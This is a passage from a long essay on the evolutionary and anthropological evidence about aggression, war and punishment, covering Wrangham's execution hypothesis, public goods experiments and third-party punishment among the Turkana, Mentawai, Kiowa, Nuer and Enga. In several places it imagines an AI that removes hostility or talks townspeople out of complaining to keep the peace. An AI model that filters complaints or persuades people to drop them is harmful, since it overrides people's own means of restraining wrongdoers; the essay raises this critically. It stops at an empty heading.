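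Chimpanzees also gang up on members of their own group, so Wrangham has to explain why this never tamed them. He examined 13 severe attacks that Boehm had collected. In one, an alpha male named Pimu bit the hand of a rival he was grooming, for no obvious reason. The two fought, and soon after the rival left, four other males arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu. He died, and the leader of the attack, Alofu, became the new alpha. Wrangham finds little sign of planning in any of the cases. In every case with a clear outcome, the male who led the gang became or remained alpha, so domineering males benefited from these attacks. To abolish the alpha position, the subordinates would have had to agree in advance on a victim and a plan, which Wrangham thinks requires language.

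He acknowledges several weaknesses in his account. Nobody knows how often people executed one another 300,000 years ago, and even recent evidence is thin because the practice tends to disappear quickly. Nobody has formally modelled when killing an alpha would bring a net benefit. Language might have come after self-domestication, in which case it could not have started the process. A comparison of Neanderthal skulls with those of early *Homo sapiens* found injuries in about 5% of each, so there is no direct evidence that our ancestors fought less.

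Other researchers doubt the anatomical argument. Domesticated species vary in which of the expected traits they have, and human faces and teeth may have shrunk for unrelated reasons. *Look past the cooperative eye hypothesis*, a review of the evolution of human eyes, describes human self-domestication as still controversial. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* offers a different explanation. Among modern hunter-gatherers, population density affects how men compete for mates, so changes in density may have altered the rewards of aggression even without executions.

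Some rival explanations give language a larger role. *Survival of the wittiest (not friendliest)* links the decline of physical aggression to the brain networks that people use for complex grammar, metaphor and humour, and suggests that early language included many insults. On this view, people may have become less violent partly by getting better at quarrelling. Other researchers propose that groups used language to shun aggressive men so effectively that these men had fewer children. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown shunning would work without the threat of execution behind it. This gap in the evidence doesn't establish that the threat was necessary. If it wasn't, groups today can restrain bullies by peaceful means alone.

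### Generous at home, hostile abroad

Fighting between groups may have shaped our better qualities too, according to a model in Choi and Bowles's *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007). In the model, altruists help other members of their group even when this leaves them worse off, and parochial individuals are hostile to outsiders. Neither trait could survive alone in the simulations. Altruists lose out to companions who take their help and give nothing back, and parochial individuals miss out on peaceful exchange and get into harmful fights. But hostility leads to war, and groups with many people who are both hostile to outsiders and generous to one another tend to win, so the two traits can spread together.

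If this is right, an AI that removed hostility between groups might also reduce generosity within them. The model alternates between long periods of peace, when tolerant and selfish people are most common, and periods of war, when parochial altruists are most common.

The idea that war made people kind to their neighbours has serious problems as an account of genetic evolution. It requires groups to differ genetically and to replace one another fairly often, but real groups rarely died out and people moved between them all the time. Wrangham adds that societies with more war tend to have more violence between individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) say in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible. A cultural version could still be true, in which people's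 preferences shift within a lifetime or over a few generations as conflict comes and goes.

Böhm and colleagues tested the assumptions behind this version in five studies with 1,121 participants. They described a person's preferences with a simple formula:

u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ

Here x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is that of a member of their group and xₒ is that of an outsider. Someone with a positive α is generous to their own group, and someone whose γ is below α favours their own group over the other. Earlier experiments had trouble separating these two preferences, because a selfish person keeps everything, which hides whom they would rather help. Böhm and colleagues therefore asked participants first to divide money between themselves and a member of their group, and then to divide money between a group member and an outsider, keeping none for themselves.

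In one study, 193 fans of two fierce German football rivals, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, could spend their own money to benefit fellow fans and harm the other side. Fans spent more if they were more generous to their own side or more biased against the other. Generosity can therefore contribute to conflict, as the model assumes. But the more generous fans also tended to be less biased, with a correlation of 0.46. Across all five studies, 43% of the measurements showed people who were generous and even-handed between groups, while only 14% showed people who were generous and mildly biased towards their own. Football rivalry is different from war, and these correlations don't show what would happen if a society lost its enemies. Still, they give little reason to think that people must dislike outsiders to be kind to their friends.

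### How old is war?

War could have shaped human nature only if it is old enough, and anthropologists have disagreed bitterly about whether it is. The dispute depends partly on how war is defined. If war requires commanders and fortifications, it is recent. Luke Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, counts any lethal violence by a coalition against another group as war, which would include raids by chimpanzees and even some ants.

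The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg made an influential case in 2013 against the idea that war is ancient. They searched ethnographies of 21 mobile forager societies and found descriptions of 148 killings, of which 34% were between groups. Most of the violence was between people who lived together, and they concluded that such foragers are not particularly warlike. Brian Ferguson also doubts that war is ancient. He argues that states and colonisers had already changed many of the societies cited as evidence for it, and he thinks researchers rely too heavily on the most violent chimpanzee communities.

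Glowacki objects that Fry and Söderberg's method treats a lack of recorded killings as evidence of peace. An ethnography that described raids but no particular death was counted as zero killings. The Yukaghir of Siberia appear in the data as having no war, although the source for that entry describes villages that kept watch for raiders. Including 13 cases that the study left out would also raise the share of killings that were between groups to 43%. Other surveys found war in about 90% of forager societies. Glowacki grants that ethnographers are more likely to write about war than about its absence, so these surveys may overstate how common war is.

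He accepts that some foragers, such as the Semai of Malaysia and the Mbuti of central Africa, had no war. But many peaceful foragers lived beside much stronger neighbours and may have avoided fighting because they could not win. If so, they are a poor guide to a world where everyone was a forager.

Skeletons cannot settle the matter, partly because very few well-preserved ones are older than about 15,000 years. Many wounds also leave no mark on bone; in a study of nineteenth-century arrow victims, only one arrow in three had damaged bone. Even a clear wound rarely shows whether the killer was a stranger or a relative. At Nataruk in Kenya, where people died about 10,000 years ago, excavators reported lethal injuries on ten of the 12 most complete skeletons. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence*, a study of a later burial in South Africa, notes that other researchers think some of that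 damage occurred after death. To make up for the shortage of skeletons, Glowacki applies the 34% figure to 61 injured ones from before the end of the last ice age, which would make about 20 of them victims of war. This estimate is little more than a guess, because some of the 61 may have been injured in accidents.

Small raids are probably older than farming and varied greatly from place to place, and war probably became much more common once societies had rulers and wealth worth seizing. Ancient people also cooperated with strangers. Eggshell beads in southern Africa travelled along networks spanning more than 3,000 kilometres, beginning about 50,000 years ago. In *The evolution of peace* (2024), Glowacki argues that cooperation between groups goes back some 300,000 years, but that the preconditions for real peace emerged only in the last 100,000. Peace is difficult partly because everyone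 has to hold back, since a single hothead can start a war. A commentary, *On peace and its logic* (2024), questions both the date and Glowacki's view that people make peace with the same traits and technologies they use to wage war.

Some peace ceremonies looked like fighting. The Ona of Tierra del Fuego ended feuds with a ceremony in which each side shot blunted arrows at the other. In the Andaman Islands, visitors from an enemy group acted out their anger. Then both sides sat down and wept together, exchanged weapons and camped together for a few days. An outsider who stopped the display of anger might have prevented the peace.

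### From past advantage to present benefit

Raiding can benefit a warrior while harming his group. Glowacki and Wrangham (2013), in *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare*, studied 20 small-scale societies and found that in 14 of them warriors could gain status by fighting. Societies that offered warriors more kinds of reward also had higher death rates from war. But the raids often hurt the warriors' own people by provoking revenge and making land too dangerous to use. In the Turkana district of Kenya, the threat of raiding left 47% of the land virtually empty, including much of the best grazing. Some groups also punished men who would not fight, as the Turkana punish deserters, so even a warrior who gained nothing might have had reason to go. Even if wars later helped states to grow, the raids still harmed the herders who lost their pasture.

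In Mouginot and colleagues' study, the two male bonobos that made physical attacks most often fathered 80% of the offspring sired by the males studied. This helps explain why the aggression persists, but reproductive success doesn't measure anyone's wellbeing, so the finding hardly shows that the community benefits.

A benefit may also outlast the behaviour that produced it. If Wrangham is right that we owe our tolerance to thousands of generations of executions, we would still not need to execute anyone today to remain tolerant next year. Aggressive tendencies might return over a much longer period without any pressure against them, but modern societies can exert that pressure through courts and prisons.

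Evolutionary evidence also doesn't justify fatalism. Glowacki points out that the researchers who are most convinced that war is ancient generally think institutions can greatly reduce it. The hawk-dove model suggests one way to do this, since increasing the penalty for attacking lowers the stable share of hawks even if nobody's temperament changes.

The evidence can suggest which behaviours to examine before removing them. The strongest candidate is people's readiness to join together against someone who dominates or cheats. Foragers apparently relied on it, and some people still want to dominate others. The arithmetic of retaliators also shows that a group might not notice the loss of this readiness until too late. Experiments on punishment can help test whether people still depend on it.

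## Does punishing free-riders leave groups better off?

A free-rider takes a share of what a group produces without contributing to it. In the public goods game, experimenters can let players punish free-riders, then remove that option and see what changes, but nobody can do this with a camp of foragers.

### The cost of one punishment

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token put in a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens, but the group as a whole gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens. If one player instead keeps all his tokens, he ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

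Now suppose each token a player spends on punishment takes three from the target. If the three contributors spend 5 tokens between them, the free-rider loses 15 and ends with 29. He would have done better to contribute and get 32.

| | Free-rider gets | Each other player gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | – | 32 | 128 |
| One free-rides, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 116 |
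| One free-rides, the others punish | 29 | 22.3 on average | 96 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

The punishment destroys 20 tokens, since the free-rider loses 15 and the punishers lose 5. If he then starts contributing, the group earns 12 more tokens a round. The group therefore needs at least two rounds of his cooperation to come out ahead, and punishing him in the last round only loses tokens.

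This assumes that the other three would have gone on contributing. If they had stopped, the group's total would have fallen to 80, and each round of full cooperation would have been worth 48 extra tokens instead of 12. A single round would then have more than repaid the cost. So the value of punishment depends heavily on how well the group would have done without it.

A player who pays the full 5 tokens to punish a free-rider gets 8 back in every later round in which the free-rider contributes, but he would do better if somebody else paid instead. If he will never meet the free-rider again, he gets nothing back. Selfish players would therefore never punish strangers they won't meet again.

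### The Zurich experiments

Fehr and Gächter (2000) showed in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that people do punish strangers. In 1996, they had 112 students in Zurich play in groups of four, with the same endowment and returns as above. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Forty students, the "partners", stayed in the same group, while a computer reshuffled the other 72, the "strangers", after every round.

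Players saw what each member of their group had contributed, but no names. The computer changed the order of the list so that nobody could follow one person from round to round. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
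|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5% of the partners gave everything they had, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the final round without it.

The threat of punishment alone accounted for some of the increase in contributions, which jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. Strangers who began with the option to punish were contributing about 12 tokens when they lost it. Eight rounds later, they were contributing slightly under 2. Ten rounds of cooperating under the threat had evidently not led them to keep cooperating without it.

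Players mostly punished free-riders. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cost him about two thirds of his earnings for the round. Players who were punished after holding something back gave more in the next round in 89% of cases among partners and 78% among strangers.

The effect on earnings was weaker. Groups with punishment earned less at first, because they punished a lot and had not yet reached high contributions. Partners earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and roughly 20% more by the last round. Strangers earned more only in the last two rounds, by about 10% at the end, so punishment probably reduced their total earnings over the ten rounds.

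In a second study, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two players met more than once. A player could spend one unit of money to reduce another player's money by three, the same rate as in the worked example. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that cooperation rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it. Fehr and Gächter called this punishment altruistic because the punisher pays for it and gains nothing, while the free-rider's next group benefits.

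### Punishing the wrong people

Even in Zurich, some players punished people who had contributed more than the average. Questionnaire answers suggested several reasons. Some players had made a mistake, and some wanted to earn more than the others. Some free-riders expected the cooperators to punish them and wanted to retaliate. Others had been punished in the previous round and took revenge on whoever contributed a lot, although they could not know who had punished them.

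Punishing people who cooperated is called *antisocial punishment*. If the free-rider in the worked example spends 5 tokens to take 15 from a contributor, the contributor ends the round with 9. She would have had 20 if nobody had contributed, so she has good reason to keep her tokens next time.

Antisocial punishment, in which people punish others who are more generous than themselves, is far more common in some places than in others. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with comparable groups of participants in 16 places. In Boston, Copenhagen and Zurich, players mostly punished free-riders, and earnings rose as the game went on. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among the places where a substantial share of students paid to punish antisocially.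 In some places, antisocial punishment completely cancelled the increase in cooperation that punishment can bring.

Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. They concluded that the option to punish benefits a society only when strong norms of cooperation accompany it. But an association across 16 groups of participants does not establish cause. People may learn whom to punish from good courts, or people who already agree about that may find it easier to build good courts.

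The order in which people play may also matter. Earlier experiments put the same players through games with and without punishment. Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2023), in *The Seeds of Success*, returned to Istanbul and used separate groups for the two games, and found that punishment significantly increased contributions. They attribute the weaker earlier results to players' experience of a game without sanctions. If they are right, a community that lost its ability to punish for a while might not recover simply by getting it back. The students in Zurich did recover at once, so this probably depends on the community.

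Antisocial punishment might also be a side effect of a preference for conformity, which leads people to punish whatever is unusual. That would fit the forager camps where troublemakers and other unpopular people risked execution along with bullies. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) tested this in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*. They used a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the first of two experiments, 544 adults played against a series of programmed partners. Most partners cooperated in one version, and most cheated in the other.

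Cheats surrounded by cheats punished cooperators much less often than cooperators surrounded by cooperators punished cheats. If people simply punished whatever was unusual, the two rates should have been similar. Antisocial punishment was also more common when most partners cooperated, perhaps because some people resent pressure to be good. Cooperators did punish cheating more when it was rare, so the majority's behaviour had some influence. But these players seem to have cared more about whether someone had cheated than about whether that person's behaviour was unusual.

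### Hitting back

In the Zurich experiments, players couldn't identify who had punished them, but outside the laboratory people often can. A tenant who warns others about his landlord, for example, may get a bad reference from him.

In a 2008 study, Nikos Nikiforakis let players in a public goods game punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that had no punishment.

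In the same year, Anna Dreber and colleagues published "Winners don't punish", an experiment in which pairs of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could also pay to punish each other. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most punished least. This doesn't prove that punishing lowered the punishers' earnings, because a player who happened to meet several cheats would earn less and also have more reason to punish.

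Also in 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment clearly benefited groups in the longer games. This may be because, as in the worked example, the losses from punishment come early, while the gains continue for as long as cooperation lasts.

But long games also give people more time for feuds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe one version of a 30-round game in which groups stay together but players cannot punish someone for what they did in an earlier round. This version, which resembles the design that Gächter, Renner and Sefton used, has the benefits of a long relationship without the grudges, whereas neighbours and colleagues usually have both.

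### 360 versions of the game

By this point researchers knew of many conditions that might affect punishment, but they could not easily compare their effects. One study varied the number of rounds and another varied the rules for retaliation, and the studies also differed in group size, stakes and participants.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had between 2 and 20 players and played for between 1 and 30 rounds. Some groups could chat, some could reward one another, and some could see one another's earnings. The cost of punishing and the size of the penalty also varied. For each combination of features, some groups could punish and others could not. In all, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions. *Science* published the study in April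 2026 with the same main figures.

On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. To find out whether groups were better off, Alsobay and colleagues needed a measure that would work across games with very different returns. They used *normalised efficiency*:

(what the group earned − what it would earn if nobody contributed) ÷ (what it would earn if everybody contributed everything − what it would earn if nobody contributed)

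All earnings are net of punishments and rewards. In the worked example, the group earns 80 if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody does. With one unpunished free-rider it earns 116, so its normalised efficiency is (116 − 80)/(128 − 80), or 0.75. Efficiency falls to 16/48, or 0.33, in the round when the others punish the free-rider, and rises to 1 once he contributes. A group that contributes nothing and still punishes has a negative efficiency.

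Punishment lowered normalised efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63 on average. A group in the worked example would go from about 114 tokens a round to about 110, so the typical loss is modest. But punishing did considerable damage. Without punishments or rewards, normalised efficiency equals the share of tokens that players contribute, so contributions of 80% would give a score of 0.80. The gap between 0.80 and 0.63 roughly measures what the groups lost by punishing, and it is more than twice the gain in contributions.

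These groups also had less to gain from punishment than the students in Zurich. Without it, they contributed 73% of their money, while the Zurich strangers contributed less than a fifth. That may be partly why punishment eventually left groups better off in Zurich but, on average, did not do so here.

The effect of punishment varied widely around the average, from a 44% loss of normalised efficiency to a 43% gain among the combinations in the first wave of games. Alsobay and colleagues had to pool similar combinations into 20 clusters to estimate these effects, because most combinations in that wave had only one group with punishment and one without.

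They then ran a validation wave of 20 new combinations chosen at random, with 8 to 12 groups playing each one with punishment and a similar number without. With punishment, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and normalised efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though chance might explain the fall in efficiency. The effect on efficiency again varied widely, from a fall of 44% (0.72 to 0.40) to a rise of 29% (0.63 to 0.81). Even in this wave, Alsobay and colleagues attribute only about a third of the variation in these estimates to real differences between the games, and the rest to chance. The most extreme results are therefore probably exaggerated, but their tests indicate that the differences are not all due to chance.

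### Why talking matters

Alsobay and colleagues used the first wave to build a statistical model that predicts how efficient a group with punishment will be, given the rules of the game and the results of groups without punishment. They tested it on the validation games and asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to make the same predictions. The model explained about half the variation in efficiency. The averaged forecasts of the academics and of the laypeople were hardly better than guessing the same number every time, and none of the 553 forecasters beat the model.

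Whether players could talk was the most useful information for prediction. When the researchers scrambled it, the model's errors grew by 60%. Errors grew by 18% when they scrambled whether players had to put money into the pot or take it out, and by 11.5% when they scrambled the number of rounds. The cost and force of punishment hardly mattered to the predictions, which is surprising because both strongly affect what players earn in a single round. Alsobay and colleagues think the context may be more important, but they also say their model may have missed the effect.

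Players who can talk can agree on what everyone should contribute before anyone gets angry. They can also explain what a punishment is for, and avoid all punishing one free-rider while another goes unpunished. Alsobay and colleagues offer similar explanations, but the experiment did not test them. Talking also helps groups that cannot punish. The model is meant to adjust for this using those groups' results, but in the first wave there was often only one such group to use. Its estimate of the effect of punishment may therefore include some of what talking would have achieved alone.

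Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. This seems to conflict with the earlier 50-round result, which came from players who could not talk. But the two studies differed in many other ways, including their participants and group sizes, so the results may not actually conflict.

The option to reward others also made punishment work better. One group of 15 used the chat to agree that everyone would spend all their coins on rewarding one another. They earned so much more than any other group that the researchers left them out of the analysis.

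In the validation games, punishment raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81 in some groups and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 in others, so an AI that removed it everywhere or preserved it everywhere would have left some groups worse off. The AI also couldn't have safely relied on experts to identify which groups punishment would help, since the academics predicted no better than the laypeople. The importance of talking suggests leaving people able to punish and making it easier for them to talk first. It also adds to the case against filtering out complaints to keep the peace.

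### How far do the games reach?

In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Mohammed Alsobay's co-author Abdullah Almaatouq warns of "a large gap" between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run experiments in the setting they care about. An AI that managed a town's disputes would also need to run separate experiments for each kind of dispute.

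The games leave out the worst harm that punishment can do. In the 1999 working paper of their study, Fehr and Gächter recall the American fuel shortage of 1979, when drivers got into fistfights with people who jumped the queue for petrol, and someone shot one queue-jumper dead. They use the story to show that people will punish free-riders they never expect to see again. But in their own experiment, punishment could never take more than a player had earned in that round. Evidence that small fines help a group doesn't support violence, even if the same anger motivates both.

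The games may also make punishment look more necessary than it is. A player in Zurich who met a free-rider could fine him or stop contributing, but stopping also hurt the other cooperators. Outside the laboratory, people can refuse to deal with a cheat, warn others about him, or take him to court.

The choice of players also matters. The founding experiments used students, and evidence reviewed by Bortolotti and colleagues (2015) suggests that students cooperate less than other people, including white-collar workers and bicycle messengers. Groups of students may therefore have had more to gain from punishment than other groups would. Alsobay and colleagues recruited players online, mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada, so their results do not show how the same 360 conditions would turn out in Muscat or Minsk.

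All these experiments also required every player to decide whether to punish. In daily life nobody prompts people to make that decision, and it is often easier to ignore a free-rider.

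## Who punishes wrongdoers in real societies?

A tenant who punishes his landlord for cheating him may only be protecting himself. A neighbour who lost nothing but still takes the trouble to punish the landlord must have another reason. If many people act like this neighbour, much of the hostility toward wrongdoers is a kind of voluntary public service, and an AI that calmed everyone down would end it. If hardly anyone does, communities must deal with wrongdoers in some other way, which the AI would need to understand before interfering.

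### A game with a bystander

In 2004 the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published an experiment on third-party punishment. One player had 100 points and could give any number of them to a second player, who had none. A bystander with 50 points watched and could spend some of them to punish the first player, who lost three points for each point spent. The first player's choice did not affect the bystander's earnings, so a selfish bystander would have kept all 50 points. Almost two thirds of the bystanders punished players who gave away less than half, and they punished more heavily the less the player gave.

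In a study published in 2006, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this game and similar ones in 15 culturally diverse populations. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* reports that they found people willing to pay to punish others across these populations, though the amount of punishment varied widely among them.

Bystanders seem to punish less than victims do. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* describes a game in which one player entrusted money to another, who could send back half of it, a quarter or nothing. Participants were less likely to punish a cheat on someone else's behalf than on their own, and they spent less on it.

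The philosopher Francesco Guala objected in 2012 that such games show that people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them money and a safe way to use it, but not what holds real communities together. In anthropology and history, he found little evidence of individuals making real sacrifices to punish others. People relied on measures that took little effort or risk, such as gossip, ridicule and avoidance, or they acted together so that each person's share of the burden was small.

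Strangers sometimes confront wrongdoers in public. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, arranged for people to litter in public, some more badly than others. Bystanders were no more likely to confront the litterer, or to refuse to help him afterwards, when the violation was worse. They did worry more that a serious offender would retaliate. In the laboratory, by contrast, punishment usually rises with the severity of the offence, and many evolutionary models of cooperation depend on this. Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that punishment by bystanders may do little to deter serious wrongs.

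### Deserters and pig thieves

The Turkana, about a million herders in northern Kenya, have no central political authority, but they can gather several hundred warriors to raid neighbouring ethnic groups for cattle. Each man runs about a 1% risk of dying. A warrior who hangs back avoids the danger, and his absence probably won't change the outcome. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 raids and found that the community punished cowardice and desertion. People criticise the offender, and men born within a few years of him may fine him or beat him together.

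The evidence comes from what herders said, not from watching raids. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Sarah Mathew spent nine and a half months in the area between 2008 and 2010. Because raiders threatened the settlements around a market town, she recruited nomadic men who were visiting the town. Whether the punishers are third parties is also debatable, because a deserter endangers the men beside him, so those who beat him may be his victims. The cooperation they enforce consists partly of stealing cattle, which helps the Turkana but harms their neighbours.

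*Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies* (Fitouchi and Singh, 2023) describes a very different system among the Mentawai, who grow sago and raise pigs on the Indonesian island of Siberut. Singh asked 95 people there about wrongs they knew of and collected 444 cases, of which 302 remained after he left out doubtful and unusual ones. Pig theft and harm to pigs made up the largest group. No third party punished the wrongdoer in any of the 302 cases. When a few offenders refused to pay what the victim asked, the victim took their property instead.

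Mentawai victims usually demand *tulou*, a payment that replaces what they lost and adds a penalty. More valuable losses lead to larger payments. Outsiders take part mainly as mediators. Mediators helped in about half of the 217 cases for which Singh had this information, and most of the unofficial ones belonged to neither side's clan. People call shamans and elders, many of whom happen to come from other clans, and do not seem to look for outsiders as such.

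A stolen pig is one family's loss, whereas a failed raid hurts everyone who took part. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the Mentawai and the Turkana. Evidence about the Kiowa, who hunted bison on horseback on the American Great Plains, supports that idea. In 1935 an anthropologist asked older Kiowa about wrongs committed before 1875, when the tribe still lived outside a reservation. Fitouchi and Singh analysed 91 of these cases.

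| Who punished the wrongdoer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 |
| The victim | 27 |
| The victim's relatives | 15 |
| The victim and relatives together | 1 |
| Third parties | 8 |

Third parties punished, or threatened to, in 7 of the 22 cases that the anthropologist considered a danger to the whole tribe, such as murder or spoiling a hunt. They did so in only 1 of 69 private disputes, most of which concerned adultery, wife-stealing or property. In two of these eight cases, a credible threat was enough. Half of the eight involved band leaders or military societies, groups of warriors who policed the summer gathering and the bison hunt.

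Kiowa third parties acted much more often as peacemakers. They intervened to calm or reconcile people in 34 of the 91 cases, including 17 of the 23 in which revenge had led to a fight. Relatives who feared for an offender's life could ask a religious specialist to take a peace pipe to the angry party. Anyone who smoked it swore to take no further revenge. The ceremony did not involve judging who was right, so neither side lost face.

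Among the Kiowa, victims or others retaliated in 42 cases, in ways that ranged from taking a daughter back from a bad husband to killing the offender. Victims received horses or other compensation in 23 cases. Fitouchi and Singh had predicted that compensation would be more common than retaliation. The counts rely on old people's memories of events 60 years earlier, so percentages calculated from them are unreliable.

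### The price of a pig

Fitouchi and Singh call their explanation the *relation-restoration hypothesis*. Suppose a man steals his neighbour's pig. The neighbour may stop cooperating with him, or take revenge so that nobody thinks he is easy to rob. The thief's family may then strike back, and a feud could harm both families far more than the loss of a pig. Returning one pig would make up the loss, but theft would then carry no risk, so the neighbour wants something extra. If he asks for too much, the thief would rather fight than pay. The two sides therefore look for a payment large enough to satisfy the victim and small enough for the thief to accept, and payments that work become customary.

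The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, had a detailed scale of such payments in the early twentieth century. The penalty was six head of cattle for adultery and forty for homicide. A killer could take refuge with a mediator known as the leopard-skin chief, whose house his enemies could not enter. The dead man's family often wanted to settle, but they would have looked weak if they had accepted cattle too quickly. The chief therefore pleaded with them, threatened to curse them, and sometimes fought a mock battle with them, until they could give in without shame. An observer who took the family's refusals literally would have thought peace was further away than it was.

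Most Nuer cared little whether a killer outside their own circle suffered for the killing. But communities did agree to the killing of people they believed to be werewolves or ghouls. These cases resemble the executions of unpopular people in forager camps. The Nuer evidence is less systematic than the rest. Fitouchi and Singh had no set of cases to count, and they had their own predictions in mind when they read the accounts, which were written by an anthropologist and a colonial official.

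For *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, Wiessner (2020) watched disputes as people settled them. Between 2008 and 2019 she gathered 333 cases from village courts among the Enga, about half a million people, mostly farmers, in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. A panel of magistrates, usually respected local leaders, hears each case outdoors before a crowd of 30 to more than 200. Most complaints concern marriage, property, land or assault. The magistrates have limited powers to impose fines and jail sentences, but they did not call the police or recommend jail in any of these cases. They relied mainly on compensation, and for theft they set it to cover the loss without adding a penalty.

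Bystanders among the Enga often pay to help the offender. In one case, a woman wanted to divorce a young man who drank and neglected his family. A leader in the crowd told the husband that he, like him, had lost his father early, and put down 160 kina, about $50, to compensate the wife and give the young man another chance. In 27 of the 42 cases Wiessner followed up, the offender and his supporters paid more than the court had ordered. Distant relatives and people outside the family made up 39% of the main helpers. Some wanted to help a relative or build a reputation, and many wanted the trouble to end. They gave little to people who kept offending, and in three cases nobody helped because the offender was stingy, uncooperative or a repeat offender.

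The Enga system can also be harsh. Some form of violent retaliation had set off or followed the original wrong in 153 of the 333 cases. Domestic violence, sometimes extremely brutal, was a factor in 73 of the 132 marriage complaints, and the courts tried hard to keep couples with children together. When a poor offender could not pay for a minor wrong, neighbours sometimes pressed the victim to accept less and praised victims who agreed. In the imagined town with fewer disputes and more wrongs, the AI uses similar persuasion to talk people out of complaining, but an Enga offender usually still has to pay something, in front of people who know what he did.

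### Evidence from sixty societies

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026), in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, found third-party punishment almost everywhere, although the studies of the Mentawai, Kiowa, Nuer and Enga make it look rare. They used an archive of ethnographies covering 60 mostly non-industrial societies, one from each of 60 regions of the world. They searched it for passages about offences, sanctions and social control, and found 15,380. At least two people independently coded each of 3,961 of these, recording whether it contained evidence of punishment by the victim or by someone else.

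A society counted as having a type of punishment if two coders had found evidence of it in each of at least two passages. By this standard, about 94% of societies had third-party punishment and about 67% had second-party punishment. The gap was larger among individual passages, 37% of which had evidence of third-party punishment and only 3% of second-party punishment.

Punishment on behalf of the community did not always depend on courts or police. Garfield and colleagues have begun to sort 1,176 passages that describe such punishment. About 38% concern formal institutions, 27% concern people acting without them, and the rest are ambiguous or involve both. Among the Copper Inuit of the North American Arctic, for example, people responded to a killing by choosing an avenger to execute the killer. The Mbuti, one of the peaceful forager societies mentioned earlier, ridiculed and shunned offenders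 and occasionally used force.

Societies with more specialised work and more political organisation had less punishment by victims and probably more punishment on behalf of the community. Where kinship played a larger part in organising life, relatives were somewhat more likely to punish on a victim's behalf. Garfield and colleagues therefore think societies differ mainly in who has the authority to punish and for whom, more than in how much they punish.

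These results are compatible with the 302 Mentawai cases in which no third party punished anyone, because the two studies measured different things. Singh counted what happened after particular wrongs and excluded any report that described a general expectation rather than an actual event. Garfield and colleagues included both events and stated rules, so a statement that chiefs fine thieves would count even if no chief had fined anyone for years.

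Their figure of 94% is also only the share of societies that have third-party punishment, and does not measure how often people use it. For example, two passages about the killing of supposed werewolves would be enough to include the Nuer, although a Nuer whose cow had been stolen could not expect strangers to punish the thief.

Definitions also explain some of the difference. Garfield and colleagues count relatives as third parties, whereas Fitouchi and Singh treat a victim's close relatives separately. If the 15 Kiowa cases in which only relatives punished the offender counted as third-party punishment, the total would rise from 8 to 23, or from 9% of all cases to 25%. But relatives cannot account for most of the result, because punishment on behalf of the wider community was far more widespread than on behalf of kin. Garfield and colleagues also count ridicule, and any other penalty people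 impose for an offence, as punishment. Crowds at Enga hearings ridiculed or swore at the parties in 35 of 311 cases, which could count as third-party punishment under this definition even though Wiessner describes the courts as restorative.

The archive probably exaggerates the role of third parties. Garfield and colleagues acknowledge that ethnographers are more likely to write about a public flogging than about a quiet argument over a pig. The study's search terms included "execution of justice" and "offenses against the state", which would tend to bring up courts and officials. So the figures of 37% and 3% don't mean that third parties punish twelve times as often as victims.

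Even with these limits, the findings from 60 societies are good evidence that third-party punishment is not peculiar to modern states or laboratories. A narrower form of Guala's objection still holds. Most of the community punishment that Garfield and colleagues found was collective and had the group's approval, which looks quite unlike a lone bystander in an experiment spending her own points to punish a stranger. We also can't tell from their evidence what the punishers lost or risked by taking part.

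### Why does anyone bother?

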